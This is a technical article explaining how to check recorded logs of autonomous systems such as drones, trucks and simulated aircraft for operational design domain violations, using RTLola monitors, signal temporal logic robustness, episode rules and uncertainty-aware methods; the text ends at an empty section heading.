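# Finding operational design domain violations in the recorded logs of autonomous systems

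## What an operational design domain is and what a log can be checked for

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers have designed an autonomous system, or one machine-learning component inside it. These conditions may include weather, light, place, traffic, height or speed. Developers and regulators use the ODD to define where the evidence for a system's safety applies. A system in service can still operate outside its ODD. An analyst can use the system's log, the time-stamped record of signals, images and internal states from one run, to find out when that happened and how it performed while outside.

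Suppose a drone uses a camera and a neural network to look for people on the ground. Its developers trained and tested the network on pictures taken from heights of 20 to 50 m and wrote that range into the person detector's operational design domain (ODD). After a flight, an engineer finds in the log that the drone spent 40 seconds at 80 m. The detector worked outside its ODD for those 40 seconds, but the engineer can't tell from the height whether it missed anybody. *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* describes a similar real system, a camera-based detector of people on the ground with a monitor that checked its ODD in flight.

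### Definitions on the road and in the air

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from road vehicles. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines it in standard J3016 as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or a feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Shakeri (2024) objects in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* that SAE does not define "operating condition" or "restriction", so two engineering teams can read the same ODD differently.

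ISO 34503, the international standard on specifying ODDs for automated driving, classifies the conditions an ODD can contain. *Defining Operational Domain and Specifying Operational Design Domains* (Shakeri, 2024) divides the top level of this taxonomy into scenery (zones, junctions), environmental conditions (weather, illumination) and dynamic elements. The dynamic elements include the subject vehicle as well as other traffic, so a car's own speed can be an ODD condition. Shakeri's worked example is Drive Pilot, the Mercedes-Benz system for motorway traffic jams. It starts only on an Autobahn in heavy traffic, with at least two lanes, visible lane markings, no tunnel and a speed of up to 60 km/h. Heavy rain, a snowstorm, heavy fog or a construction site triggers a request that the driver take over.

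An ODD exit is the moment when a system in operation leaves its ODD. An ODD violation is a period in which the system operates while at least one condition of its ODD does not hold. A log can contain a violation without an exit if the system starts operating outside its ODD. The drone's height condition also fails on the ground and during the first 20 m of its climb, so counting every failed condition as a violation would add one at the start and end of every flight. These are violations only if the detector was running at the time, which the analyst has to determine from the log.

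In his formalization paper Shakeri puts the idea into set notation. List the attributes that matter, A₁ to Aₙ, and let Dᵢ be the set of values that Aᵢ can take. The product D₁ × … × Dₙ then contains every possible combination of conditions. A specification is a set of statements joined by "and", for instance "road type = motorway", and the ODD is the set of combinations that make the whole specification true. Call the combination that the vehicle's sensors measure at this instant the current operational domain, COD. Monitoring then comes down to one equivalence:

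COD ∈ ODD ⇔ Spec(COD) = true

Because "and" joins the statements, a single false one puts the system outside.

Shakeri calls the full product the operational domain (OD). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses OD differently. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), OD means the operating conditions of the whole AI-based system, and ODD means those of the "AI/ML constituent", the part that holds the learned model. The ODD refines the OD and can add parameters that have no meaning for the aircraft as a whole, such as the brightness and contrast of a camera image or blur from vibration. Its ranges are often narrower than those of the OD, for example with stricter weather limits, but in exceptional cases they are wider, where a wider range improves the model. If the drone as a whole may fly up to 120 m, then at 80 m the aircraft is inside its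 OD while its person detector is outside its ODD. A violation report therefore has to name the system or component whose domain was violated.

EASA's definition covers the distribution of the parameters as well as their range. A fleet that always flies at 49 m stays within the range at every instant but may still depart from the distribution in the ODD, which an analyst can notice only across many logs. There is no single agreed way to draw the boundary. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) offer what they call a first rigorous characterization for aviation and distinguish it from the scenario-based approach used for road vehicles. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a tabular language for ODs and ODDs on the grounds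 that developers get no further guidance on how to define them. The concept paper is only guidance. In November 2025, EASA launched its first regulatory proposal on AI with a three-month public consultation, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

### Surroundings, place and the system's own state

Shakeri's small example specification has three statements: the vehicle drives only on motorways, there are no pedestrians on them, and its speed is at most 60 km/h. Each can fail for a different kind of reason. If a pedestrian walks onto the motorway, the surroundings have changed while the car behaved normally. If the car takes an exit onto a rural road, it has left the permitted roads. If it reaches 70 km/h, its own state has passed a limit. For the drone, the corresponding events are fog drifting in, a climb to 80 m, and a gust that tilts the airframe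 until the camera points at the horizon.

All of these count as ODD violations, but an analyst who groups them together loses information, because they call for different remedies: a better forecast or a landing rule for the fog, a height limit in the flight controller for the climb, and perhaps a stabilised camera mount for the tilt. The log also records some of them better than others. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates system variables, such as position and velocity, from environment variables, such as weather and lighting. A drone needs its height and attitude to fly, so its log will normally contain both, but it may have no instrument for detecting fog.

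The division is not always clear, since EASA notes that the permitted range of one parameter can depend on the value of another. Shakeri derives such a dependency from UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, which allows speeds of up to 130 km/h and requires a forward detection range of at least 150 m at that speed. In his example, a vehicle with only a camera cannot meet that requirement in the dark, so its ODD excludes 130 km/h at night. Such a vehicle therefore leaves its ODD if it keeps driving at 130 km/h as night falls. The analyst has to choose whether to attribute the violation to the speed or the light, so two analysts who sort violations by cause may classify the same one differently.

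### During the run or after it

A runtime monitor is a program that reads a stream of signals and reports whether a stated condition holds. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025), an introduction to the specification language RTLola, describes runtime monitoring as evaluating a running system's behaviour against a formal specification. A monitor can run the same check on live data (online monitoring) or on a finished log (offline monitoring).

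Online monitoring leaves time to act. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) describes monitors for research drones whose warnings can trigger a return to base or an emergency landing. In the test flight reported in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), the monitor sent its findings to the remote pilot's ground station. Offline monitoring helps people who examine the system's behaviour afterwards. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) mentions an "ethical black box", which records sensor input and internal state so that investigators can check a system's decisions after a failure. EASA's concept paper combines the two uses. It calls for ODD monitoring that supports analysis of cases where the input did not match the expected ODD, and says data recording should support continuous safety assessment and accident investigation.

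Checking a log afterwards has some advantages over monitoring during operation. An online monitor that receives a single reading of 52 m has to decide at once whether the drone has left its ODD, whereas an analyst can look at the next ten readings to see whether the value was a spike or the start of a climb. Other records can fill gaps in the log, such as visibility that a nearby weather station measured but the drone did not. Reviewers can also go through the images and count the people the detector missed.

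The analyst can also check a log against a different ODD from the one in force when the log was recorded. EASA uses the term *novelty* for data that lie inside the ODD as written but would lie outside it if the ODD had one more parameter. Suppose the drone's ODD covers height, light and rain but not ground surface, and the detector fails over snow. The frames over snow count as inside the ODD until the developers add ground cover as a parameter and exclude snow. Revising an ODD this way is a good way to improve it. But if developers redraw the boundary around failures they have already seen, violations and failures will coincide in those logs by construction, so they need new logs to test whether the boundary predicts failures.

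Offline analysis happens too late to change what the vehicle did, and it cannot check anything the vehicle did not record. For example, an ODD may exclude smoke when the vehicle has no smoke detector, as in an example from Shakeri. The verdict for that condition should be "unknown". A separate problem arises when the specification does not mention smoke at all. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, every value of an unmentioned attribute is allowed, so even thick smoke would count as inside the ODD. A log with no reported violations can therefore mean that all conditions held, that the vehicle did not measure some of them, or that the specification left some out.

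### Domain and performance are separate questions

Each stretch of a log falls into one of four cases, depending on whether the system was inside its ODD and whether it performed well. The cases are shown here for the drone's person detector.

| | Performs well | Performs badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the ODD** | At 35 m it marks every person in view. | At 35 m it misses a person in patchy shade. |
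| **Outside the ODD** | At 80 m, in clear light, it marks every person in view. | At 80 m people cover too few pixels and it misses them. |

Whether leaving the domain goes with worse performance is a question about all four cells. The comparison runs between two rates:

- outside the ODD: bad stretches ÷ all stretches outside
- inside the ODD: bad stretches ÷ all stretches inside

Suppose the drone's logs contain 40 minutes outside the ODD, of which 2 include a missed person, and 1,000 minutes inside, of which 50 do. Both rates are 5 per cent. A report that described only the two bad minutes at 80 m would suggest a link between leaving the ODD and missing people, which these numbers do not support. Collections that begin from accidents have this weakness because they include only cases where something went wrong. Even when the rates differ, something other than leaving the ODD may be the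 cause. For example, if the pilot climbed to 80 m to get above smoke, the smoke may have hidden the people.

The drone's minutes are harder to sort into the table's two columns than into its two rows. The height signal is enough to determine the row, but determining the column requires knowing who was really on the ground, which somebody has to supply from outside the detector.

The table includes violations without failures and failures without violations because the two terms describe different things. EASA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component "can no longer function as intended", while a violation concerns the conditions of operation. Dario and colleagues argue for monitoring the ODD because performance might decrease outside it, without necessarily causing a safety problem. Developers can also set a limit with a margin, or at the edge of what they had the budget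 to test, so the detector may well work at 80 m. Dario and colleagues also note that ODD monitors may overlook failures of the learned model inside the boundary, such as the case of the person in patchy shade.

A violation is also distinct from an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which is one unlike the data on which a model was trained. People write down an ODD, whereas the training distribution depends on what the dataset happened to contain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the difference with a traffic-sign detector. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a vehicle developed for the European market. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is inside the ODD, but the model may never have learned it, so Hodge and colleagues count it as OOD with respect to the model.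 Conversely, a car whose ODD limits it to 60 km/h violates that ODD by driving at 70, but each camera frame may look just like the frames in the training set because a single image contains little information about speed.

Researchers disagree on how far to separate ODD violations from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Hodge and colleagues treat recognising that a system has left its ODD as a job for OOD detection. Dario and colleagues accept that the ODD and the training distribution are unrelated in theory, but they draw the training distribution inside the ODD because safety authorities recommend collecting training data to represent an ODD specified beforehand. They reserve "OOD threat" for inputs that are inside the ODD but outside the training distribution. The distinction is worth keeping when working with logs, because an OOD detector scores how unusual an input is and can fail to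 flag any part of the car's run at 70 km/h.

Even a perfect OOD detector would not fill in the performance columns. Dario and colleagues cite earlier work by Guerin and others that defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is acceptably accurate. A model can generalise to some inputs unlike its training data and fail on others that closely resemble that data, so unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error. Similarly, the 80 m in the drone's log gives the engineer a reason to check those 40 seconds of images for errors, but an ODD violation alone doesn't establish that the model made any.

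## Turning a written domain into a check that runs on a log

The person detector's ODD specifies a height of 20 to 50 m, and the drone's log has a column headed "alt". A program can find the 40 seconds at 80 m only after somebody has matched that column to the ODD's height range. In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* (2024), Torens, Gupta and colleagues set out a method in which software generates most of the monitor from a model of the ODD, but a person still has to match the ODD's parameters to columns in the log.

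### From a domain model to triggers

The method starts with a domain model, a tree of the factors that affect the operation. Engineers draw it in ODME, a graphical tool the group developed. The drone's tree has three main branches. The environment branch covers weather, airborne particles, radio links and light. The static entities branch includes landing pads, trees and buildings, and the dynamic entities branch contains the drone and any intruding aircraft. Each leaf has attributes with permitted ranges. Together these ranges form the drone's OD, within which the user can define several ODDs.

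For the drone's person detector, the ODD has four conditions:

- height from 20 to 50 m
- speed from 0 to 10 m/s
- pitch from −10 to +10 degrees
- roll from −10 to +10 degrees

All four limits match the team's training data. Below 20 m, people look too big in the image, high speed can reduce image quality, and tilt changes the perspective. Torens and colleagues mention time of day and image brightness as possible additional limits but leave them out, so a night flight at 35 m would pass their check.

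ODME exports the ODD as a YAML file, a plain-text format of nested names and values. Each parameter's entry gives its data type, lower and upper bounds, and optional warning bounds slightly inside them. A Python program translates the file into an RTLola specification, which has input streams, which carry the raw columns of the log; output streams, which the monitor computes from the inputs; and triggers. The program writes one trigger for each bound. A second script reads the log's column headings and declares every column as an input, because RTLola can't parse the log otherwise.

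A person has to map the parameter names in the model to the column names in the log. The drone runs the PX4 autopilot software, which produces dozens of log files per flight, and the four ODD parameters are spread over at least two of them. The model's "Altitude_m" maps to the log's "alt", and "Speed_ms" maps to "vel_m_s". The choice of column affects what the check measures. The drone's speed parameter maps to ground speed in the GPS file, but for a simulated airliner in the same paper it maps to airspeed. A drone that hovers in a wind of 12 m/s has an airspeed of 12 m/s and a ground speed of zero, so it violates the speed limit under one mapping and not under the other. Ground speed is the better choice if the limit is meant to prevent blurred pictures of people.

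The spread over several files also creates a timing problem for a single verdict on the whole ODD, because height and pitch may arrive at different instants. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* explains that an RTLola stream that reads two inputs directly updates only when both receive a new value at the same time. The "hold" operator avoids this by taking the latest available value of each. The triggers that Torens and colleagues generate don't need "hold" because each tests one parameter, but an expression such as "height and pitch are both within bounds" does.

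An engineer can write a specification once and use it at several stages of development. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024) generated RTLola monitors for Volocopter's electric multi-rotor aircraft and integrated them into log-file analysis, test rigs and test flights.

Mistakes in the ODD file carry over into the triggers. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, address this with a configuration language that checks types and ranges before it exports the ODD. In their road example, lane width must be between 2.7 and 3.2 m, and the direction of travel has no default, so an engineer who forgets to set it gets an error. These checks catch missing or impossible values, but not a wrong value that is within the allowed range. Skoglund and colleagues also note that there is still little guidance on connecting ODD definitions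 to real-time monitoring. Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, describe a follow-up project that exports the ODD in the format of OpenODD, a car industry standard, and combines monitoring with a simulator that renders rain, snow, fog and daylight. The work is ongoing, and they report no results.

### The altitude example

The height condition shows how much can go wrong in the mapping. The YAML file gives heights above the ground, whereas the PX4 log, according to Torens and colleagues, gives altitude in millimetres above sea level. The triggers in their paper contain neither the original numbers nor millimetres:

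| | Lower bound | Lower warning | Upper warning | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAML file (m above ground) | 20 | 25 | 45 | 50 |
| Triggers as printed | 200 | 205 | 225 | 230 |
| Same limits in the log's unit (mm above sea level) | 200,000 | 205,000 | 225,000 | 230,000 |

Every printed trigger is 180 higher than the value in the YAML file, which implies that the ground is 180 m above sea level and the log is in metres. But the raw column is in millimetres, so a drone standing on that ground would have an altitude of 180,000. The trigger "alt > 230" would then be true for every sample, and the lower-bound trigger would never be true. The team may have converted the column before running the check, but the paper doesn't show that step.

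Torens and colleagues suggest two remedies. An engineer can convert the unit and add the offset by hand, for instance in an additional mapping file. Alternatively, the monitor can take the first altitude in the log as zero and measure every later one from there. With the operators from the tutorial, the second remedy could look like this:

```
input alt: Float64
output ground := ground.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: alt)
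output height := (alt - ground) / 1000.0
trigger height > 50.0 "above the ODD"
```

At the first sample, the second line has no previous value to copy, so it uses the current altitude. At every later sample it copies its previous value, so the stream "ground" keeps the first altitude for the whole flight. The third line subtracts "ground" and converts to metres.

Measuring height from the start of the recording works if the drone starts on the ground and the terrain is flat. If the recording starts when the drone is already at 30 m, a later climb to 80 m appears as 50 m and the trigger does not fire. If the drone flies over a hill 40 m high, a height of 60 m above the take-off point is only 20 m above the people below. The trigger then reports a false violation, because the limit exists to keep the drone from flying so high that people look too small.

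The tilt conditions have a different problem. Torens and colleagues list two files for the drone, one with GPS positions and one with attitude setpoints. A setpoint is the value the autopilot is steering towards, not a measurement. If a gust tilts the airframe to 15 degrees while the autopilot is commanding 2, a check on the setpoint will miss the ODD violation. A check meant to protect the camera's view should use the measured attitude.

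### Tests on drone logs and simulated flights

Torens and colleagues tried the method on two sets of logs. The first came from flight tests in HorizonUAM, a German Aerospace Center (DLR) project. In these tests, a DJI M600 Pro drone stood in for an air taxi approaching a landing spot and checked the spot for people. The researchers pasted the generated specification and a flight log into RTLola's web interface. The monitor's output listed the altitude trigger, which they interpret as a violation of the altitude bound.

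The second set of logs came from FlightGear, a flight simulator. The learned component detected other aircraft and was trained only on synthetic images from within its ODD: 10,000 to 15,000 feet, 300 to 430 miles per hour, and pitch and roll within 10 degrees. Each simulated Boeing 737-200 started in the air inside these limits. A script then changed the autopilot's target for speed, altitude, pitch or heading to push the aircraft outside them. A new heading can break the roll limit because an aircraft banks to turn, even though heading itself isn't an ODD condition. The simulator wrote position, orientation and speed to a file every 200 milliseconds, and the researchers report that they could validate the monitoring on these logs.

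These tests show that the chain from model to trigger runs and can produce a report on real and simulated logs. They don't show how often it errs, because the paper doesn't count the violations that the monitor missed or reported wrongly. The drone result is weaker than the simulated one because there is no independent record of when the drone left its bounds, and a unit error like the one above would also have put the altitude trigger in the output. In simulation, an analyst could check the monitor's report against each violation that the script creates. That check wouldn't cover missing samples or sensor noise unless somebody added them to the simulator's clean output. The tests also don't measure how well the detectors perform outside the ODD.

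### Conditions that no sensor measures directly

Height, speed and tilt are easy cases because a column exists for each. "No more than light rain" has no such column on most drones. Torens and colleagues point to a two-part ODD language by Irvine, Schwalb and others (2021), whose second part adds a statement that derives a named condition from measurements. They quote this example:

```
DETERMINE light_rain WHEN
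  droplet_size < one AND rain_rate < 2
```

The ODD can then use the term "light_rain", and the monitor evaluates the two numbers that define it. The rule makes the term testable and gives other engineers a specific limit on the rain rate that they can object to. The rule also needs units, which this short example leaves out.

Deriving a condition in this way still requires reliable inputs. For a drone without a rain gauge, Torens and colleagues suggest taking the rain rate from external weather data. But a station 10 km away may report 1 mm per hour while a shower passes over the drone, and the rule will then give the wrong answer even though its logic is correct. Some conditions have no usable measurements behind them. An ODD can easily exclude cobblestones, for example, but Torens and colleagues note that a sensor may struggle to tell them from concrete. They conclude that if no sensor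 or outside source can show whether a condition holds, the system cannot determine whether it is inside its ODD and therefore cannot safely use the learned component. The same applies when a sensor fails during the flight.

The consequences are milder for a finished log, because the analyst can leave out the "unknown" stretches when comparing operation inside and outside the domain. Letting the rule classify those stretches by default would be a mistake. When the rain rate is missing, a program that reports a violation whenever it can't confirm light rain will report violations throughout the gap, while one that requires evidence of heavy rain will report none.

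### Robustness: by how much a condition holds

A trigger gives the same result at 51 m as at 80 m. Signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about signals over time, can distinguish the two. *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2026) defines STL for finite traces, which suits finished logs because they have a last sample.

An STL formula is built from conditions of the form f(x) ≥ 0, where x is the state of the system at one sample. For example, the upper height limit is written as 50 − h ≥ 0. Formulas combine such conditions with "not", "and" and "or", and with operators over time. "Always[a,b] φ" means that φ holds at every step from a to b steps ahead, and "eventually[a,b] φ" means that it holds at one or more of those steps. "φ until ψ" means that ψ holds at some step and φ holds at every step before that.

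Each formula also has a robustness value, written ρ, which measures the margin by which it holds or fails:

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| always[a,b] φ | the smallest ρ(φ) between a and b |
| eventually[a,b] φ | the largest ρ(φ) between a and b |

A positive value means that the log satisfies the formula and a negative one that it violates it. At zero the signal is exactly on the limit. For the height condition the rules give

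ρ(20 ≤ h ≤ 50) = min(h − 20, 50 − h)

so the margin is 15 m at a height of 35 m, −2 m at 52 m and −30 m at 80 m.

Joining conditions with "and" means taking the smallest of their margins, even when the margins are in different units. Suppose a drone must stay between 20 and 50 m in height and between −10 and 10 degrees in pitch, and the log shows it at 47 m and 7.5 degrees. Its margins are 3 m and 2.5 degrees, so pitch counts as closer to its limit, although metres and degrees can't be compared. Dividing each margin by half the width of its permitted range removes the units and gives 3/15 = 0.2 for height and 2.5/10 = 0.25 for pitch, so height is now closer to failing. The scaling never changes a margin's sign, so it affects how near misses and violations are ranked but not whether the log satisfies the ODD.

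Over a whole flight, "always" keeps only the worst sample, so a flight with one reading of 52 m and a flight with ten minutes at 52 m both score −2 m. An analyst who wants to relate violations to performance also needs the number and length of the excursions, and has to group the samples to get them.

### From samples to episodes

In RTLola, a trigger is a stream with a true or false value each time the monitor evaluates it. At one sample every 200 milliseconds, 40 seconds at 80 m yield 200 true values from what most people would call one violation. The analyst therefore needs a rule that turns samples into episodes, and different reasonable rules give different counts. Suppose the drone's log has one height per second:

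| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height (m) | 48 | 52 | 46 | 51 | 53 | 49 | 54 | 55 | 47 | 44 |

The simplest rule counts each unbroken run above 50 m as one episode. One refinement is to ignore runs shorter than a minimum duration. Another is to use separate entry and exit thresholds, so that an episode starts above 50 m but ends only when the drone descends below 48 m. A third is to merge runs separated by a short gap.

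| Rule | Episodes (seconds) | Number | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run above 50 m | 2; 4–5; 7–8 | 3 | 5 s |
| Minimum duration of 2 s | 4–5; 7–8 | 2 | 4 s |
| Start above 50 m, end below 48 m | 2; 4–8 | 2 | 6 s |
| Merge across gaps of 1 s | 2–8 | 1 | 7 s |
| Minimum duration of 3 s, then merge | none | 0 | 0 s |
| Merge, then minimum duration of 3 s | 2–8 | 1 | 7 s |

The last two rows use the same two rules in a different order, which changes the result from no violation to one lasting seven seconds. The exact thresholds also matter. If the analyst reused the 45 m warning bound as the exit threshold, the log would contain one eight-second episode, from second 2 to second 9.

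These choices affect the comparison of performance. Suppose the detector missed only one person, in second 8. The share of episodes with a miss is then one in three under the first rule, one in two under the second, and one in one after merging. Under the fifth rule the log has no violation, so the miss counts as a failure inside the ODD. Counting seconds instead of episodes makes the rate less sensitive to the choice of rule, at one in five under the first rule and one in seven after merging, but the fifth rule still places the miss inside the ODD. An analyst should choose the rules before looking at the misses and report how the result changes under a few others.

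Schirmer cites ARP6539, an aviation guidance document, on the need for monitors to tolerate signals that briefly cross a limit without endangering safety, such as a sudden false jump in GPS position. His RTLola example counts consecutive samples above the altitude limit and triggers a report when the count passes ten. That takes eleven samples, which is about two seconds of data in the FlightGear logs and eleven seconds in the log above. Setting the duration in seconds is safer. The RTLola tutorial does so with a sliding window that is true only if every value in the last five seconds was true.

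The window delays the report by five seconds, but in a finished log the analyst can move the start of the episode back to the first sample that crossed the limit. Both methods assume that a brief excursion is harmless, which is reasonable for a GPS jump but not for a camera that points at the horizon for one second while someone walks under the drone.

### Whether the system noticed and responded

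Once the log has episodes, the analyst can also check whether the system detected that it had left its ODD and whether it then reached a minimal risk condition, the stopped or otherwise safe state for a system that can't continue. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) analyses these steps for automated trucks that drive between logistics hubs. Its argument that a truck poses no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD rests on three claims: the truck determines the ODD parameters correctly, it classifies the exit as an exit, and the classification leads to a minimal risk manoeuvre. In the paper's worked example, the general template lacks the third claim. The engineers have to add it because a system can recognise heavy snow correctly and still drive on.

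Loba and colleagues give neither a formula nor a time limit. In signal temporal logic, the check could read:

always( exit → eventually[0, a] ( noticed ∧ eventually[0, b] safe ) )

Here "exit" is true at the first sample of an episode that began inside the ODD, "noticed" is true when the system's own records show it classified the situation as outside, and "safe" is true while the system is in its minimal risk condition. The system has *a* seconds to notice and then *b* seconds to reach the minimal risk condition, and the developer has to supply both numbers.

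Suppose a = 2 and b = 30, and heavy snow begins 100 seconds into a truck's log. If the truck detects at 101.5 seconds that it has left its operational design domain, and is stopped on the hard shoulder at 125, the formula holds. If it stops only at 140 seconds, the formula fails, because the 38.5 seconds since detection exceed b.

The "exit" signal must come from a source other than the system's own ODD monitor. If the analyst takes "exit" from the truck's snow detection and that detection fails, the log contains no exit, so the formula is true for the whole drive and the check misses the most serious failure. Weather records or people who review the camera images can provide an independent signal. Loba and colleagues treat the rate of missed snowfall detections as a separate indicator to monitor after the trucks go into service.

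They also propose a success rate for minimal risk manoeuvres, defined as the share of triggered manoeuvres that ended in a minimal risk condition. This rate leaves out exits that triggered no manoeuvre. If a fleet had 15 exits, detected 10 of them and brought 9 of those trucks to a safe stop, the success rate would be 90 per cent, but only 60 per cent of exits would have ended safely. The formula above counts all 15 exits.

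Some exits end without any manoeuvre because the system returns to its ODD. A drone that climbs to 52 m and comes back down after three seconds does not need an emergency landing. Replacing "safe" with "safe or back inside the ODD" in the check allows for this, although the analyst may not want the check to also pass a truck that kept driving through snow until the snow stopped.

Logs that end early need separate treatment. If the recording stops ten seconds after the exit, the truck still had time to respond. On a finite log, "eventually" requires the event to happen before the log ends, so this case counts as a failure. The RTLola tutorial instead implements deadlines with a timer that starts at an event and tests a condition once, when it expires. If the log ends first, the timer never fires and the monitor reports nothing, which looks like a success. Under either method, the analyst should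 set such cases aside as undecided. Crashes can cut recordings short, so these logs may well be among the most important.

### Locating the part of the specification that failed

A flight has phases, and an ODD condition may apply to only some of them. A single negative robustness value for the whole flight doesn't show which phase went wrong. Schirmer addresses this with temporal behavior trees. Robotics engineers use behavior trees to program a robot's tasks as a hierarchy of steps, and the temporal version puts an STL formula at each leaf. Other nodes specify whether the parts occur in sequence or in parallel, whether one is a fallback for another, and whether a part has a time limit or repeats. His main example is an autonomous drone landing on a ship. The drone flies to a position relative to the ship, holds that position for a while, moves above the touchdown point and descends.

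Trace segmentation cuts the log into pieces and assigns each piece to a part of the tree. The robustness of a sequence of two parts T₁ and T₂ shows how this can work:

ρ(T₁ then T₂) = the largest value, over all possible cuts, of min( ρ(T₁ before the cut), ρ(T₂ after the cut) )

The calculation finds the cut that makes the log fit the specification best. For example, a search drone must stay at or below 30 m during its climb phase and between 20 and 50 m during its search phase. Its log contains heights of 2, 6, 12, 56 and 40 m.

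| Cut after sample | Margin in climb (m) | Margin in search (m) | Smaller of the two (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | −14 | −14 |
| 2 | 24 | −8 | −8 |
| 3 | 18 | −6 | −6 |
| 4 | −26 | 10 | −26 |

The best place to split the log is after the third sample. The climb then satisfies its formula, and the search violates its formula by 6 m. A simple check for the 20 to 50 m range would also have flagged the first three samples, when the drone was only taking off. Segmentation can therefore separate phases in logs that don't record when the detector was running.

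Because the calculation favours the specification, a loosely written phase can hide a violation. If the climb formula required only that the drone eventually reach 25 m, the cut after the fourth sample would give margins of 31 m and 10 m, and the 56 m reading would count as part of a successful climb.

Schirmer found a similar weakness in an earlier definition of the time-limit node. In his example, a specification requires event a within 10 steps and then event b within 10 more. In a 30-step log, a happens at step 9 and b at step 25, so the log should fail. The earlier definition applied each limit only to the first ten steps of a piece of the log. Cutting the log at step 20 therefore satisfied both limits and left the steps between 10 and 20 unexamined. His revised definition requires each piece to be no longer than its limit. The log now fails because 30 steps can't be divided into two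 pieces of at most 10. An exit-response check written as "notice, then stop" would have had the same gap under the earlier definition.

Trace repair takes a log that violates its specification and finds the smallest change that makes the log satisfy it. In the five-sample log, lowering the fourth height from 56 to 50 m is enough if each sample can change independently. The repair shows which sample is at fault and how large the correction is. A real drone can't change one height without affecting the ones around it, so a repair meant to show what the aircraft should have done must also be a path it could fly. Schirmer tested his offline methods on cases including the ship landing and reports that the experiments demonstrate their practical use.

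For the person detector, a repaired log gives a flight path that stays within the height limit. It can't show whether the detector would have found a missed person from 50 m, because the camera took no picture from that height.

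## How missing samples, noise and monitor errors distort the result

A monitor can test only the values in the log. If a drone records its height every five seconds, it can climb above its 50 m limit and come back down between two readings without the monitor detecting it. Sensor noise can push a reading over the limit while the drone stays below it. The monitor can also be wrong, especially when it uses camera images to detect conditions such as fog. These errors change both the number of violations an analyst counts and the comparison of performance inside and outside the ODD.

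Many monitoring tools ignore these problems. *Active Monitoring with RTLola* (2025) notes that many frameworks assume the monitor can observe every change in the system. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026) says that most stream-based tools do not explicitly account for uncertain measurements, so their verdicts may seem more certain than the measurements justify. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) surveys 186 papers on uncertainty in systems that combine software with physical machinery, and lists only 22 that deal with noisy, missing or partial observations.

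### Violations between two samples

An analyst can fill a gap in a log by repeating the last value or drawing a straight line to the next one. Ghosh and André (2024), in *Offline and Online Energy-Efficient Monitoring of Scattered Uncertain Logs*, warn that either method can produce a "safe" verdict for a system that was unsafe between samples. They instead use rough knowledge of how quickly the system can change to limit the possible values in the gap, because if any value were allowed, every gap could contain a violation.

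In a simplified example, the drone's log records a height of 44 m and, five seconds later, 45 m. Suppose the drone can climb or descend at no more than 2 m/s.

| Seconds after the first reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest point it can reach from 44 m | 44 | 46 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 54 |
| Highest point from which it can still return to 45 m | 55 | 53 | 51 | 49 | 47 | 45 |
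| Highest possible height (the smaller of the two) | 44 | 46 | 48 | 49 | 47 | 45 |

The drone could have climbed to 52 m by the fourth second, but it couldn't then have descended to 45 m one second later, so it stayed below the 50 m limit. If it can climb and descend at 3 m/s, the same calculation allows 51 m at the third second, so the gap may hide a violation. Between whole seconds, the drone could have reached 52 m and spent up to 1.3 seconds above the limit.

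Ghosh and André replace the speed limit with an uncertain linear dynamical system, written

x⁺ = Λx

Here x holds the system's variables at one time step, such as height and climb rate, and x⁺ holds them one step later. Λ is a matrix in which some entries are ranges instead of single numbers, so one starting state leads to a whole set of possible next states. The samples are sets too. A reading of 1 from a sensor with an error of 5 per cent becomes the range from 0.95 to 1.05. To check an ODD with this method, an analyst would enter the states outside the ODD as the "unsafe" region. The algorithm then works through the log:

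1. From each sample, it computes the set of states the system could be in at every time step before the next sample.
2. If the set at some step overlaps the unsafe region, it keeps only the overlap.
3. It computes where the system could get to from that overlap by the time of the next sample.
4. If the result is compatible with the next sample, it reports "unsafe" and stops. Otherwise it carries on.

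Steps 2 to 4 are the refinement, which removed the 52 m in the example. When a sample's time is also uncertain, for instance because of a network delay, the algorithm repeats the check for every possible pair of sample times.

The method can give false alarms because the sets it computes contain every state the system could have reached according to the model, and some it couldn't have reached. The software can add more of these unreachable states during refinement because it draws a box around each of two sets before computing their overlap. Longer gaps between samples make false alarms more likely because the extra states can build up from step to step.

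A "safe" verdict covers every discrete time step, including those missing from the log, but a violation could still start and end between two steps. The verdict can also be wrong if the model doesn't bound the system's actual behavior. For example, a model that leaves out gusts would rule out a climb that a gust caused.

### Tests on simulated logs

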